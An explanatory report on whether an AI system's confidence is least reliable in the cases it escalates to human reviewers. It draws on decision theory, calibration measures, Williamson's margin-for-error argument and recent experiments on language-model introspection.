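# Whether the cases an AI system escalates to people are the ones where its self-assessments are least reliable

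## How AI systems choose which cases to pass to people

Organisations that use AI for large numbers of decisions often let it make only those where its answer seems reliable, and a person decides the rest. Depending on the field, researchers call handing a case to a person deferral, referral, triage or rejection; this report uses *escalation* for all of them. The system usually chooses which cases to escalate using a self-assessment, an estimate of whether its own answer is right. A self-assessment given as a number between 0 and 1 is a *confidence*. Because cases are selected this way, the person who receives them never sees a representative sample of the system's work, and it is an open question whether the system's confidence is still informative on those cases. Its self-assessments might be least reliable there.

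In the Dutch breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a hybrid approach that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested on past scans. Their AI model estimates the probability of malignancy for each scan and how uncertain that probability is. When the uncertainty is low, the system alone decides whether to clear the scan as normal or recall the woman for further tests. When the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

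The researchers used half of 41,469 exams from Utrecht to set the thresholds and the other half to test the scheme. The model was certain about 38% of the exams. Letting it decide those on its own would have barely changed the results of screening, with 23.6 recalls per 1,000 exams against 23.9 under double reading, and 6.6 detected cancers per 1,000 against 6.7. A scan with cancer scored higher than a scan without it about 96% of the time when the model was certain, compared with 87% when it was uncertain. But in one exam, the model would have confidently cleared a cancer that the screening programme had caught. The patient was a 52-year-old woman, and the two radiologists had disagreed about her scan.

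Verboom's reason for computing the uncertainty separately was that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability of malignancy is a poor guide to its own reliability.

Some systems choose cases for people by criteria other than the model's confidence. In a trial of 31,301 women summarised by cancer.fr, the AI cleared the scans it rated as low risk and radiologists read the rest, which cut their workload by 63.6%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. This system selects scans by cancer risk, with no separate measure of how sure the model is. Social media companies combine several criteria. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) explains that its systems remove most violating posts automatically and send other suspect posts to review teams. Under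 *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta reserves the most complex and high-impact decisions for people. A Meta reviewer may not know whether a post was sent to them because the system was unsure or because a mistake would have serious consequences.

### The threshold rule

Both grounds fit into one simple calculation. Suppose that each escalation costs c_l in a person's time, and that each uncorrected error costs c_w, which is larger. If the system has a chance p of being right, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w, because the error cost falls due only when the answer is wrong. Escalating costs c_l whatever p may be. Acting is at least as cheap as escalating when

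(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l, that is, when p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the *escalation threshold*. If an error costs five times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. If it costs twenty times as much, the threshold rises to 0.95, so the system escalates more cases when the stakes are higher, even if it is no less sure of its answers. If an error costs only twice as much, the threshold is 0.5, and the system never escalates a yes-or-no question, because the likelier of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

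DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, apply this rule to agents built on language models and prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost. The proof assumes that the system's confidence equals its *true chance*, the actual frequency with which it is right on cases like the one at hand. It also treats a case as settled once it reaches a person: the person costs time and never makes a mistake. Neither assumption is safe. On the first, the same paper works out what a steady bias does. A system whose confidence runs 0.1 above its true chance behaves exactly like an accurate system with a threshold 0.1 lower, so it acts on cases that it should have passed on. (The eight language models in their experiments behaved as if they had widely different thresholds to begin with.)

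The idea is much older than language models and goes back to the reject option that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970 for pattern recognition, which lets a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, credits the rule to an even earlier paper of Chow's, from 1957. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, Chow's threshold is 1 − c, so a rejection penalty of 0.2 gives 0.8 again. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule needs only which side of the threshold a case falls on. The system answers whether its chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96, and escalates whether it is 0.55 or 0.75. A confidence estimate can therefore be good enough to run the rule but too crude for a reviewer who wants to read the number itself.

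Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually are not. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) goes further and calls Chow's rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, because they are inexact. Every deployed system relies on such scores. People still use thresholds, and reasonably so, but the rule is guaranteed to minimize expected loss only when the true probabilities are known.

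Two lines of research have grown out of the reject option. *Selective prediction* keeps the fixed penalty for each case the system leaves unanswered and does not model who will answer it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, which replaces that penalty with the likely loss of a particular decision-maker. The system may therefore keep a doubtful case if that person would do even worse on it.

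### A running example

A hypothetical system handles 1,000 cases, and its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Its confidence in each case equals its actual chance of being right. An error costs five times as much as a review, so the system passes a case to a person when its confidence is below 0.8.

| Confidence | Cases | Share right | Errors | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
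| 0.5 to 0.6 | 200 | 55% | 90 | Escalated |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 200 | 65% | 70 | Escalated |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 75% | 50 | Escalated |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 85% | 30 | System acts |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 200 | 95% | 10 | System acts |

The *escalated set* holds 600 cases, and the system would have been right on 65% of them. The *accepted set* holds the 400 cases on which the system acts alone, and it is right on 90% of those. So 210 of the system's 250 errors reach a person. The reviewer may not correct them all, because they have to be found among 390 correct answers.

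Suppose each review counts as one unit of loss and the reviewer catches every error in the escalated cases. The reviews then add 600 and the 40 missed errors add 200, for a total loss of 800. Escalating every case would give a loss of 1,000, and escalating none would give 1,250. If the system's confidence were 0.1 too high, its effective threshold would drop to 0.7. It would then escalate 400 cases and miss 90 errors, for a total loss of 850. A modest bias changes the total only slightly because acting and escalating have nearly the same expected loss in the cases whose handling changes.

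### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

"Reliable self-assessment" can mean more than one thing, and much of the disagreement about escalated cases comes from running the meanings together.

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are right. If only 60% of its answers at 0.9 are right, it is overconfident at that level. Calibration is measured over a set of cases, so it depends on which cases are included. A system can be calibrated overall but overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones.

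*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. (The mammography figures of 96% and 87% are also AUROCs, but they measure how well scans with cancer are ranked above scans without, not how well the model's right answers are ranked above its wrong ones.) The system in the running example has an AUROC of 0.72, even though its confidence equals its true chance of being right in every case. Its ranking is imperfect because an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right can still be wrong, and an accurate confidence score can't show in advance whether it will be.

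The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. A system that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25 however often it is right. The running example scores 0.167.

If the system gave the same answers but reported a confidence of 0.75 on all 1,000 cases, it would be perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 750 of them. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence would be useless for sorting cases. A threshold of 0.8 would escalate all of them, and a threshold of 0.7 would escalate none.

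Suppose instead that the system moves each of its original confidences halfway towards 1, so that 0.5 becomes 0.75 and 0.8 becomes 0.9. The order of the cases and the AUROC of 0.72 stay the same, but the system is now overconfident almost everywhere. With the threshold still at 0.8, it escalates only 200 cases and lets 160 errors through. By the earlier calculation, the total loss is 1,000, the same as for sending every case to a person. An engineer who notices the overconfidence can restore the original split by raising the threshold to 0.9. Changing the threshold can't fix the system that always reports 0.75, because any threshold escalates either all of its cases or none.

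Both altered systems have a Brier score of 0.1875. Because the score depends on both calibration and discrimination, an engineer cannot tell from it alone which of the two has gone wrong.

Rabanser concludes more generally that adjusting confidence scores without changing their order cannot repair a bad ranking. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, goes further and calls calibration the wrong target for escalation. Maganti tested a model that traces blood vessels in images of the retina and found that temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by a single constant, did not improve the choice of which pixels to hand over. The experiment is limited evidence because the correction hardly changed the calibration either (the average error stayed at 0.038 with one method of estimating uncertainty and rose from 0.037 to 0.039 with the other).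 Rabanser's point holds without the experiment, but it applies only to choosing cases. A reviewer deciding how far to trust the answer in a case already handed over still needs a confidence score that matches how often such answers are correct.

### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer sees the system's confidence only for cases the threshold has already selected. In the running example, the system is wrong on 25% of all cases but on 35% of those in the reviewer's queue, where its confidence never exceeds 0.8. A reviewer who judged the system by its overall record would therefore trust it too much on escalated cases. One who rejected every escalated answer as suspect would discard the 390 that are right.

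Designers have to judge how reliable an AI system's opinion is on escalated cases when they decide whether to show it to reviewers. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a scheme for German screening much like the Dutch one. Radiologists received the scans that the AI was unsure about without being told how it had classified them, so the researchers did not have to guess how radiologists would react to the AI's opinion. In a working clinic, hiding that opinion would protect radiologists if the AI's confidence is misleading on escalated cases, but would waste useful information if it is sound.

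There are three views on whether an AI system's self-assessments are least reliable in the cases it escalates. One is that they are, because the system is worst at assessing itself near the threshold between acting and asking. Another is that well-calibrated confidence stays calibrated in the escalated cases. If the system escalates on its confidence alone, answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are still right 70% of the time. The third is that the worst self-assessments are in cases the system never escalates, like the cancer that the Dutch model would have cleared with certainty.

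## The view that self-knowledge fails near the escalation threshold

The best argument for distrusting a system's self-assessments near the threshold draws on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), which argues that there is almost no condition, not even being in pain, that people can always tell they are in. When a condition fades gradually, there are moments near its boundary when a person is still in it but cannot know that they are. An escalation threshold is the same kind of boundary, so a system that hands over every case it cannot vouch for will hand over all the cases too close to the threshold.

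### The cold morning

Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if everyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. People who have never considered the question can still be in a position to know, provided they would know once they had done what they could to settle it. Having hands is not luminous, because a blind and paralysed person might have hands and be unable to tell (Berker 2008, *Luminosity Regained*). Feeling cold looks like a far better candidate, since anyone who feels cold seems already to have everything they need to know that they do.

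Chapter 4 of Williamson's book describes a person who feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning this person does nothing except attend to how cold they feel. The warming is so gradual that they notice no change from one millisecond to the next, and if dawn comes at six there are 21.6 million milliseconds before noon. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, reconstructs the argument from premises that cannot all be true. In plain words, they are:

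1. The person feels cold at dawn.
2. The person does not feel cold at noon.
3. Whenever the person feels cold, they know that they feel cold.
4. Whenever the person knows that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later.

At dawn the person feels cold. By premise 3 they know that they feel cold, so by premise 4 they still feel cold a millisecond later. The same two premises apply at that later moment, so they also feel cold a millisecond after that. After 21.6 million such steps, it follows that the person feels cold at noon, which contradicts premise 2.

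Premises 1 and 2 only describe the morning. Premise 3 is luminosity applied to someone who is paying full attention. Premise 4 applies the *margin for error* principle, on which a person knows that a condition holds only if it also holds in every case they could not tell apart from the present one. Williamson keeps premise 4 and rejects premise 3, so at some point in the morning the person feels cold and cannot know it.

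The reason to accept premise 4 is that knowledge requires more than being right by luck. Srinivasan imagines someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that the rain they see is a prankster's projection on a screen outside. They would have believed the same thing if the real rain had just stopped, so they do not know that it is raining. The person on the cold morning is in a similar position at the last moment of feeling cold. A millisecond later they no longer feel cold, but because they cannot notice the difference, they could easily still believe that they do.

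The chain of tiny steps resembles the old puzzle about baldness, in which losing one hair never makes a man bald and yet he ends up bald. That puzzle depends on the vagueness of the word "bald". Srinivasan argues that Williamson's argument doesn't depend on vagueness, because even if being in the condition requires at least 100 units of some sensation, someone with exactly 100 units still cannot know that they meet the requirement. This matters for escalation because a threshold of 0.8 is also precise.

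### From feeling cold to meeting a standard

What follows applies Williamson's argument to AI systems that escalate cases, about which Williamson makes no claim. "I feel cold" is replaced by "my chance of being right here is at least 0.8", the standard the system in the running example has to meet before it acts. Saying that a system "knows" it meets the standard need only mean that its self-assessment is correct and could not easily have been wrong.

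Consider a series of cases whose true chances fall from 1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.0001. The system meets a standard of 0.8 at the start of the series and fails it at the end. If it cannot tell neighbouring cases apart, it knows that it meets the standard in one case only if it also meets it in the next. So if it always knew when it met the standard, meeting it in one case would imply meeting it in the next, and so on down to the case with a true chance of 0.5, where it fails. There must therefore be cases in which the system meets the standard and cannot know that it does.

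The closest published argument about AI is in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026). Agolli imagines an agent that has correctly found a security hole in a software library. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns, without pointing to any error, that investigations like this one are usually defective. The warning is mistaken this time, but the agent has good reason to accept it. Agolli argues that the good general record of an agent's self-assessments does not settle whether the agent should drop its conclusion, because the record covers all cases and the question concerns only those where conclusion and self-assessment disagree. Escalated cases are also a subset, so a good general record does not settle how reliable self-assessments are in them either. However, Agolli's argument rests on evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning and gives no special role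 to cases near a threshold, so the view that self-knowledge fails there has to rely on Williamson instead.

### How many escalated cases are unknowable

How much this matters in practice depends on the width of the margin. A margin of 0.05 is reasonable, because an engineer with good records could achieve about that. If the engineer has 256 past cases of the same kind and the system was right on about 80% of them, the standard error of that percentage is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 256), or 0.025, so the usual 95% range extends about 0.05 on either side. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

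Suppose now that the system in the running example cannot tell apart cases, among the 1,000, whose true chances differ by less than 0.05. It can know that it meets the standard only when the true chance is at least 0.85, because then every case it might confuse with this one also meets the standard. It can know that it fails only when the chance is below 0.75, so between 0.75 and 0.85 it cannot know whether it meets the standard.

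| True chance | Cases | What the system can know | If it acts only on knowledge | If it acts on its best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 500 | That it fails the standard | Escalates | Escalates |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | 100 | Neither | Escalates | Mostly escalates |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | 100 | Neither | Escalates | Mostly acts |
| 0.85 to 1 | 300 | That it meets the standard | Acts | Acts |

A system that acts only when it knows that it meets the standard escalates 700 of the 1,000 cases. These include all 200 cases of unknowable status, as the view implies, but those make up only 29% of the escalated cases. The other 500 are known failures, in which the system correctly judges that it falls short. A reviewer who assumed that self-knowledge had failed in every escalated case would therefore be wrong about most of them.

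The share grows as the system gets worse at telling cases apart. With a margin of 0.1, it would escalate 800 cases, and in half of them it could not know whether it met the standard. If higher stakes raised the threshold to 0.95, a system with a margin of 0.05 could know that it met the standard only if it were certain to be right. It would escalate practically everything, including many cases it would have been better off handling itself.

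In the example with a threshold of 0.8, this caution adds little to the total loss, which rises from 800 to 812.5. The system needlessly escalates the 100 cases between 0.8 and 0.85. Acting on one of them would have caused an average loss equal to 0.875 of a review, while escalating it uses a whole review. Egré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, calls a belief safe if one avoids false belief in similar cases, and robust to the extent that one also has true beliefs in similar cases. By these definitions, the cautious system is safe but not very robust, because it never wrongly judges that a case meets the threshold but fails to identify 100 cases that do.

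The cautious rule is also hard to follow because the system would have to recognise when it has the knowledge that the rule requires, and the margin applies to that recognition too. If it knows that it meets the standard only above 0.85, it can know that it knows only above 0.9. Requiring this extra layer of knowledge would raise the number of escalated cases to 800. Another layer would raise it to 900, and with one more, every case would be escalated. Williamson uses margins for error to argue that people can know something without knowing that they know it. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) goes further, with models in which an agent can know something even though its own evidence makes it almost certain that it does not know it. A cautious system could therefore escalate some answers that it knows.

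Engineers usually take the simpler course of applying the threshold rule to the system's best estimate, whether or not the system could know that the case is above the threshold. Suppose the estimate can be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The system then escalates 600 cases, as it did in the original example. The cases whose status the system cannot know now fall on both sides of the threshold. Of the 100 cases between 0.75 and 0.8, the system escalates 75 and acts on 25. Of the 100 between 0.8 and 0.85, it escalates 25 and acts on 75.

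So the reviewer receives 100 cases of unknowable status among 600, and the system keeps another 100 among the 400 it handles alone. They make up 17% of the escalated set and 25% of the accepted set, so under this rule they are more concentrated among the cases that no person sees. If the system escalated only a small part of its work, they would be more concentrated in the escalated set, because a band that splits evenly makes up a larger share of the smaller set. But escalation gathers up the unknowable cases only when a system refuses to act without knowledge. Even with 50 cases on the wrong side of the line, acting on the estimate gives a total loss of about 804, which is lower than the cautious system's 812.5.

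### Whether belief and condition can come apart

Most critics of Williamson attack premise 4. Berker's objection starts from the plausible idea that a person does not know something if they could easily have believed it falsely. Premise 4 requires more than this, because the thing must still be true a millisecond later even if the person has stopped believing it by then. Suppose a person stops believing that they feel cold at the very moment they stop feeling cold. They never have a false belief about it, so the argument does not apply to them.

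Many philosophers think that someone who reflects carefully cannot feel cold without believing that they do, or believe it without feeling cold. *Luminosity Regained* accuses Williamson of assuming that a condition and one's beliefs about it can be "radically disjoint". Anyone who believes in luminous states would reject that assumption from the start, so his argument could not persuade them.

Srinivasan replies by considering what could easily have happened as well as what did. Someone who believes something in one situation is disposed to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. The person on the cold morning may, by luck, stop believing that they feel cold exactly when it stops being true. But with the same sensations, the belief could easily have lasted a millisecond longer, and that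 is enough to deprive them of knowledge. Berker had considered a similar argument and found it hard to accept, because repeated small steps lead to a possible person who feels extremely hot but believes they feel cold. Srinivasan sees nothing absurd in such a person, who might have undergone prolonged psychological priming, for example, and would be nothing like the person in Williamson's story.

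This reply fails if the feeling and the belief occur together in every possible situation. For that case, Srinivasan follows Williamson in moving from belief to degrees of confidence. Even if the belief that one is cold ends exactly when the feeling does, a moment later the person is still nearly as confident of being cold, and that confidence is misplaced. On this view, a person knows something only if it is also true in similar cases where they are almost as confident of it.

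Berker thinks this asks too much, and his example happens to resemble an escalation rule. He measures feelings of cold in an invented unit, the freezon, and imagines a person who goes from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon. The person's confidence that they feel cold falls in exact proportion. It counts as belief only above 0.8, which corresponds to 30 freezons, the same point at which they stop feeling cold. This person is never wrong about whether they feel cold, and it is hard to see how anyone could be more reliable. Yet by the stricter principle, they do not know that they feel cold at the last cold moment, merely because their confidence is slightly below 0.8 one moment later.

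Srinivasan answers that someone's confidence can track a quantity exactly and still be poor judgment. In one of her examples, Henry watches a glass fill with water, and his confidence that it is at least half full always equals the proportion that is full. When the glass is a fifth full, he is 20% confident that it is at least half full, although anyone can see that it isn't. Henrietta is a much better judge. She watches a full glass drain, and her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway point, then climbs steeply to 80% when the glass is half empty. But at 49% empty she is already 79% confident of something false, and Srinivasan points out that she would sometimes act on it.

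Unlike Henrietta, who sometimes acts just below the threshold, the system escalates every time its confidence is 0.79, because the program compares that number with 0.8. Srinivasan allows that a creature could have luminous states if its confidence jumped at exactly the right place, but observes that physical systems rarely behave like that. Software routinely does. However, the program's jump comes where its *confidence* reaches 0.8, while the standard concerns the true chance. The program would escape the argument only if its confidence and the true chance always crossed the threshold together.

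Berker's objection has real force for feelings but little for an escalating system, because nothing guarantees that the system's confidence will change with its true chance of being right. A person's coldness and their belief about it are both states of the same mind, and one is arguably part of the other. A system's chance of being right about a mammogram depends on the scanner, the patients and the disease as well as on the system. If a hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images, the true chance may drop while the confidence stays the same. Nobody has thought that facts like these were luminous, so the conclusion that self-knowledge fails near the threshold is better supported for escalation than for feelings, but also less surprising.

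Another reply to Williamson concerns beliefs about one's own beliefs. Some philosophers hold that people find out what they believe by thinking about the subject of the belief. Someone asked whether they believe it will rain, for example, thinks about the weather. If so, their confidence that they hold a belief may track the belief exactly. It might jump from none to full as soon as the belief forms, which leaves no nearby case in which they are almost certain of a belief they don't have. Or it might match their confidence in the belief itself, as a display wired to a thermometer matches its reading. The display is just as reliable at 40 degrees even if the thermometer is about to read 41. On accounts like these, a person could always know what they believe even if they could not always know whether they feel cold. Whether human minds work this way is an open question, and research showing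 that people's confidence often tracks their accuracy offers only indirect support.

The corresponding claim is easy to accept for software, because a program that has stored a confidence of 0.81 can read the number back and determine without error that it is above the 0.8 threshold. But the program cannot always determine whether its true chance of being right is above the threshold, which is what matters to the patient.

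### Whether language models fit the premise

Srinivasan defends the margin for error as an empirical claim about "creatures like us", whose beliefs do not change much between very similar situations. She grants that other possible creatures might be different. Agolli raises a similar possibility for AI agents. People tend to assume that they can use whatever sensitivity they have to their own mistakes when they judge their own reasoning. In an artificial agent, information about errors might affect which conclusions the agent keeps without reaching the part that assesses them. A language model's stated self-assessment could then be cruder than the information inside the model, and rounding its stated confidence to 0.8 or 0.9 would make it cruder still.

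A model would escape the argument only if its self-assessment changed at the same point as the condition it assesses. Erratic changes between similar cases would only make false self-assessments more common. The best hope would be introspection so exact that the model's belief about its condition always matched the condition. The opponents of Williamson whom Berker describes claim roughly this about human feelings. Researchers have recently run several experiments to look for such introspection in language models.

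*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested models' self-reports against an internal state that researchers can measure directly. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, so researchers can compute which of two nearly identical sentences it rates as more probable, and then ask it which one is better English. The study covered 21 open models of between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Both methods were mostly accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). If the models had special access to their own states, a model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The study found no evidence that they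 did.

They contrast this with an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. Each model predicted itself better than other models trained on the same facts could predict it. This is evidence for some special access, although Song and colleagues note that the effect appeared strongly only after training and that differences between the models might explain it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also cites work in which a model needed much less training data to explain itself than to explain another model.

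In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added that pattern to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the Anthropic models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he used the best layer and strength. Some of these answers came before the model had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. In a related test, he inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply. The model said it hadn't intended the word, but accepted it as intended if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" beforehand. Its reports thus depended partly on its internal states, but Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain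 the norm". The most capable models did best, so later ones may well do better.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the successes show a model monitoring itself. They added trials that left the model's internal activity alone and instead used a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. The models still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, so they seemed to detect that something was odd without identifying what it was.

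The same paper re-examines a test in which models predicted how firmly they would hold to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. A simple classifier that saw only the names involved did at least as well as the models. It was right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B, and 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. The models may therefore have been making good guesses from the question rather than introspecting.

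Escalation requires a model to judge when its own reports are correct, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) comes closest to testing this. Eight open models reported whether someone had interfered with their computation and gave a confidence in each report. Confidence predicted whether a report was correct better than chance in only two of the models, with AUROCs of 0.647 and 0.587. Those two models are small, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the task is unusual, so these results are weak evidence of how well a large model judges its answers to ordinary questions.

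The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *Introspective Machines* that language models may be able to introspect better than people do. But nothing in these experiments suggests that models introspect precisely enough to avoid the margin for error, so the premise probably fits current models at least as well as it fits people.

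This result is weaker than it may sound, because a system with poor introspection can still accurately estimate its chance of being right. If a question resembles others that models of its kind often get wrong, that is a good enough reason for low confidence, even if an outside classifier could reach the same estimate. These experiments also do not show how wide the margin is. To find out, researchers would need pairs of questions on which they already knew the model's true chances of being right, and would have to test how far apart those chances must be before the model could tell which answer was safer.

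### Not knowing and being wrong

A margin of any width leaves some cases in which the system cannot know whether it meets the standard, but its confidence in those cases need not be wrong. This is clearest when the argument uses probability instead of knowledge, a version that 3:16 AM's *Why Williamson’s Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* explains in connection with exam standards. Near the boundary, a person's evidence is spread over cases on both sides, and if the spread is even, the probability that the condition holds approaches one half.

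For an escalating system, this means distinguishing its confidence in its answer from the probability that its true chance of being correct is at least 0.8. With errors of up to 0.05 in either direction, an estimate of 0.82 means that the true chance lies between 0.77 and 0.87, and there is a 70% probability that the system meets the standard. At an estimate of 0.8, that probability is only 50%, so the system is about as unsure as it can be whether it meets the standard, even though its 0.8 confidence in the answer may be accurate.

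The same essay describes a toy model of Williamson's in which it is 4 o'clock and a person's evidence cannot distinguish 3, 4 and 5. They give each a probability of one third, so they don't know the time, but the average of the possibilities is exactly 4. The arithmetic carries over. Take 300 cases to which the system gives a confidence of 0.8, and let the true chance be 0.75 in a hundred of them, 0.8 in another hundred and 0.85 in the rest. The system will be right on 75 + 80 + 85 = 240, which is 80%. It is perfectly calibrated at that level and cannot say of any single case whether it meets the standard. (Whether calibration also survives the sorting of cases by a threshold is a separate matter, and one that allows of proof.)

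A system can also be miscalibrated without any such ignorance. If its confidence were always 0.1 too high, it could still tell every case apart, and subtracting 0.1 would correct the error. No similar adjustment would help the calibrated system that cannot tell 0.78 from 0.82.

A system with a margin of 0.05 is just as imprecise at 0.6 as at 0.8. It cannot distinguish 0.58 from 0.62, but this does no harm because both are plainly below the 0.8 threshold. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.9, the range in which the system cannot tell whether its confidence meets it moves to between 0.85 and 0.95, although the system has not changed. This argument therefore gives a reviewer no reason to trust a confidence of 0.78 less than one of 0.6.

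In the toy model, the system's confidence is accurate around the threshold of 0.8 and goes wrong only on the very easiest and very hardest cases. Its confidence is the average of the possibilities it can't rule out, and that average is correct only when the possibilities lie evenly around the truth, which they can't at the ends of the scale. When the system is certain to be right, it can confuse the case only with harder ones, so with a margin of 0.05 its confidence is 0.975, which is slightly too low. On a yes-or-no question where its true chance of being right is 0.5, it can confuse the case only with easier ones, so its confidence is 0.525, which is slightly too high.

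## The view that calibrated confidence keeps its meaning after escalation

A decision theorist would argue that a calibrated confidence score is as useful after escalation as before it, because sorting cases by confidence cannot change how often the cases at a given confidence turn out right. If answers given at 0.6 are right 60% of the time, anyone can use that number to calculate expected loss. The system's threshold rule is only one such calculation, and the reviewer and whoever manages the review queue can use the same number in their own decisions about the escalated cases.

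### Why sorting leaves calibration alone

Write C for the system's confidence and t for the escalation threshold. Calibration means that P(right | C = c) = c for every value c that the system reports. The system escalates when C is below t, so for any c below t,

P(right | C = c, escalated) = P(right | C = c, C < t)

= P(right | C = c) = c.

The second line follows because anyone who knows that C is 0.6 already knows that it is below 0.8, and so learns nothing new from the escalation. If the system gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.6, all 100 go to the reviewer, and 60 of them are still right. The same argument applies to the accepted set.

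*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch et al., 2022) defines *selective calibration* as calibration among the cases that a rule selects. This is generally a separate requirement from ordinary calibration, because a rule may select on something other than the score (covered in a later section). If the rule selects only on the score, a calibrated score meets the requirement automatically.

The result can help a manager choose which escalated cases to review. Suppose the reviewer in the running example falls behind and can read only 400 of the 600 escalated cases. If the manager accepts the system's answers in the 200 cases with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, the scores predict 50 errors. They predict 90 if the manager instead accepts the answers in the 200 cases between 0.5 and 0.6.

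The proof requires calibration at every level of confidence, not just on average. Suppose the system moves each original confidence halfway towards 0.75. Its average confidence is still 0.75 and it is still right on 75% of all cases, so it looks sound overall. But with the threshold at 0.8, it now escalates 700 cases, reports an average confidence of 0.71 on them and is right on only 67.5%. It reports 0.625 for its least confident answers, which are right only half the time.

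The proof also covers the calibrated system of the previous section, which could not tell on which side of the threshold a case lay.

### What the selection costs

Escalation does narrow the range of confidence that the reviewer sees, which makes confidence less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones. A short calculation shows how much less.

Take two cases at random and call the higher confidence H and the lower one L. The AUROC concerns pairs in which exactly one answer is right. If confidence equals the true chance, the right answer is the more confident one with probability H(1 − L) and the less confident one with probability L(1 − H). The difference between the two is H − L. Their sum averages 2m(1 − m) over all pairs, where m is the mean confidence. When confidence is spread evenly over an interval of width w, two random points in it lie w/3 apart on average. So the share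 of correctly ordered pairs exceeds the share of wrongly ordered ones by (w/3) / (2m(1 − m)), and because the two shares add up to 1,

AUROC = 1/2 + w / (12m(1 − m)).

In *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, Stern (2023) derives the same formula by integration for medical risk scores. He also shows that a perfectly calibrated model's Brier score is m(1 − m) minus the variance of its confidence, which is w²/12 when the confidence is evenly spread.

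| | All cases | Escalated set | Accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of confidence | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Mean confidence and share right | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.220 | 0.087 |

Whether the system's self-assessments are least reliable in the cases it escalates therefore depends on the measure. They are as well calibrated in those cases as in any others, but they are worse by AUROC and the Brier score.

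The drop in AUROC matters to a reviewer who hopes to find errors by checking the least confident answers first. Over all 1,000 cases, right answers have an average confidence of 0.78 and wrong ones 0.67. In the queue, the averages are 0.66 and 0.63. The gap is smaller there because the system already used confidence to decide which cases to escalate, so confidence is much less useful for ranking the cases in the queue.

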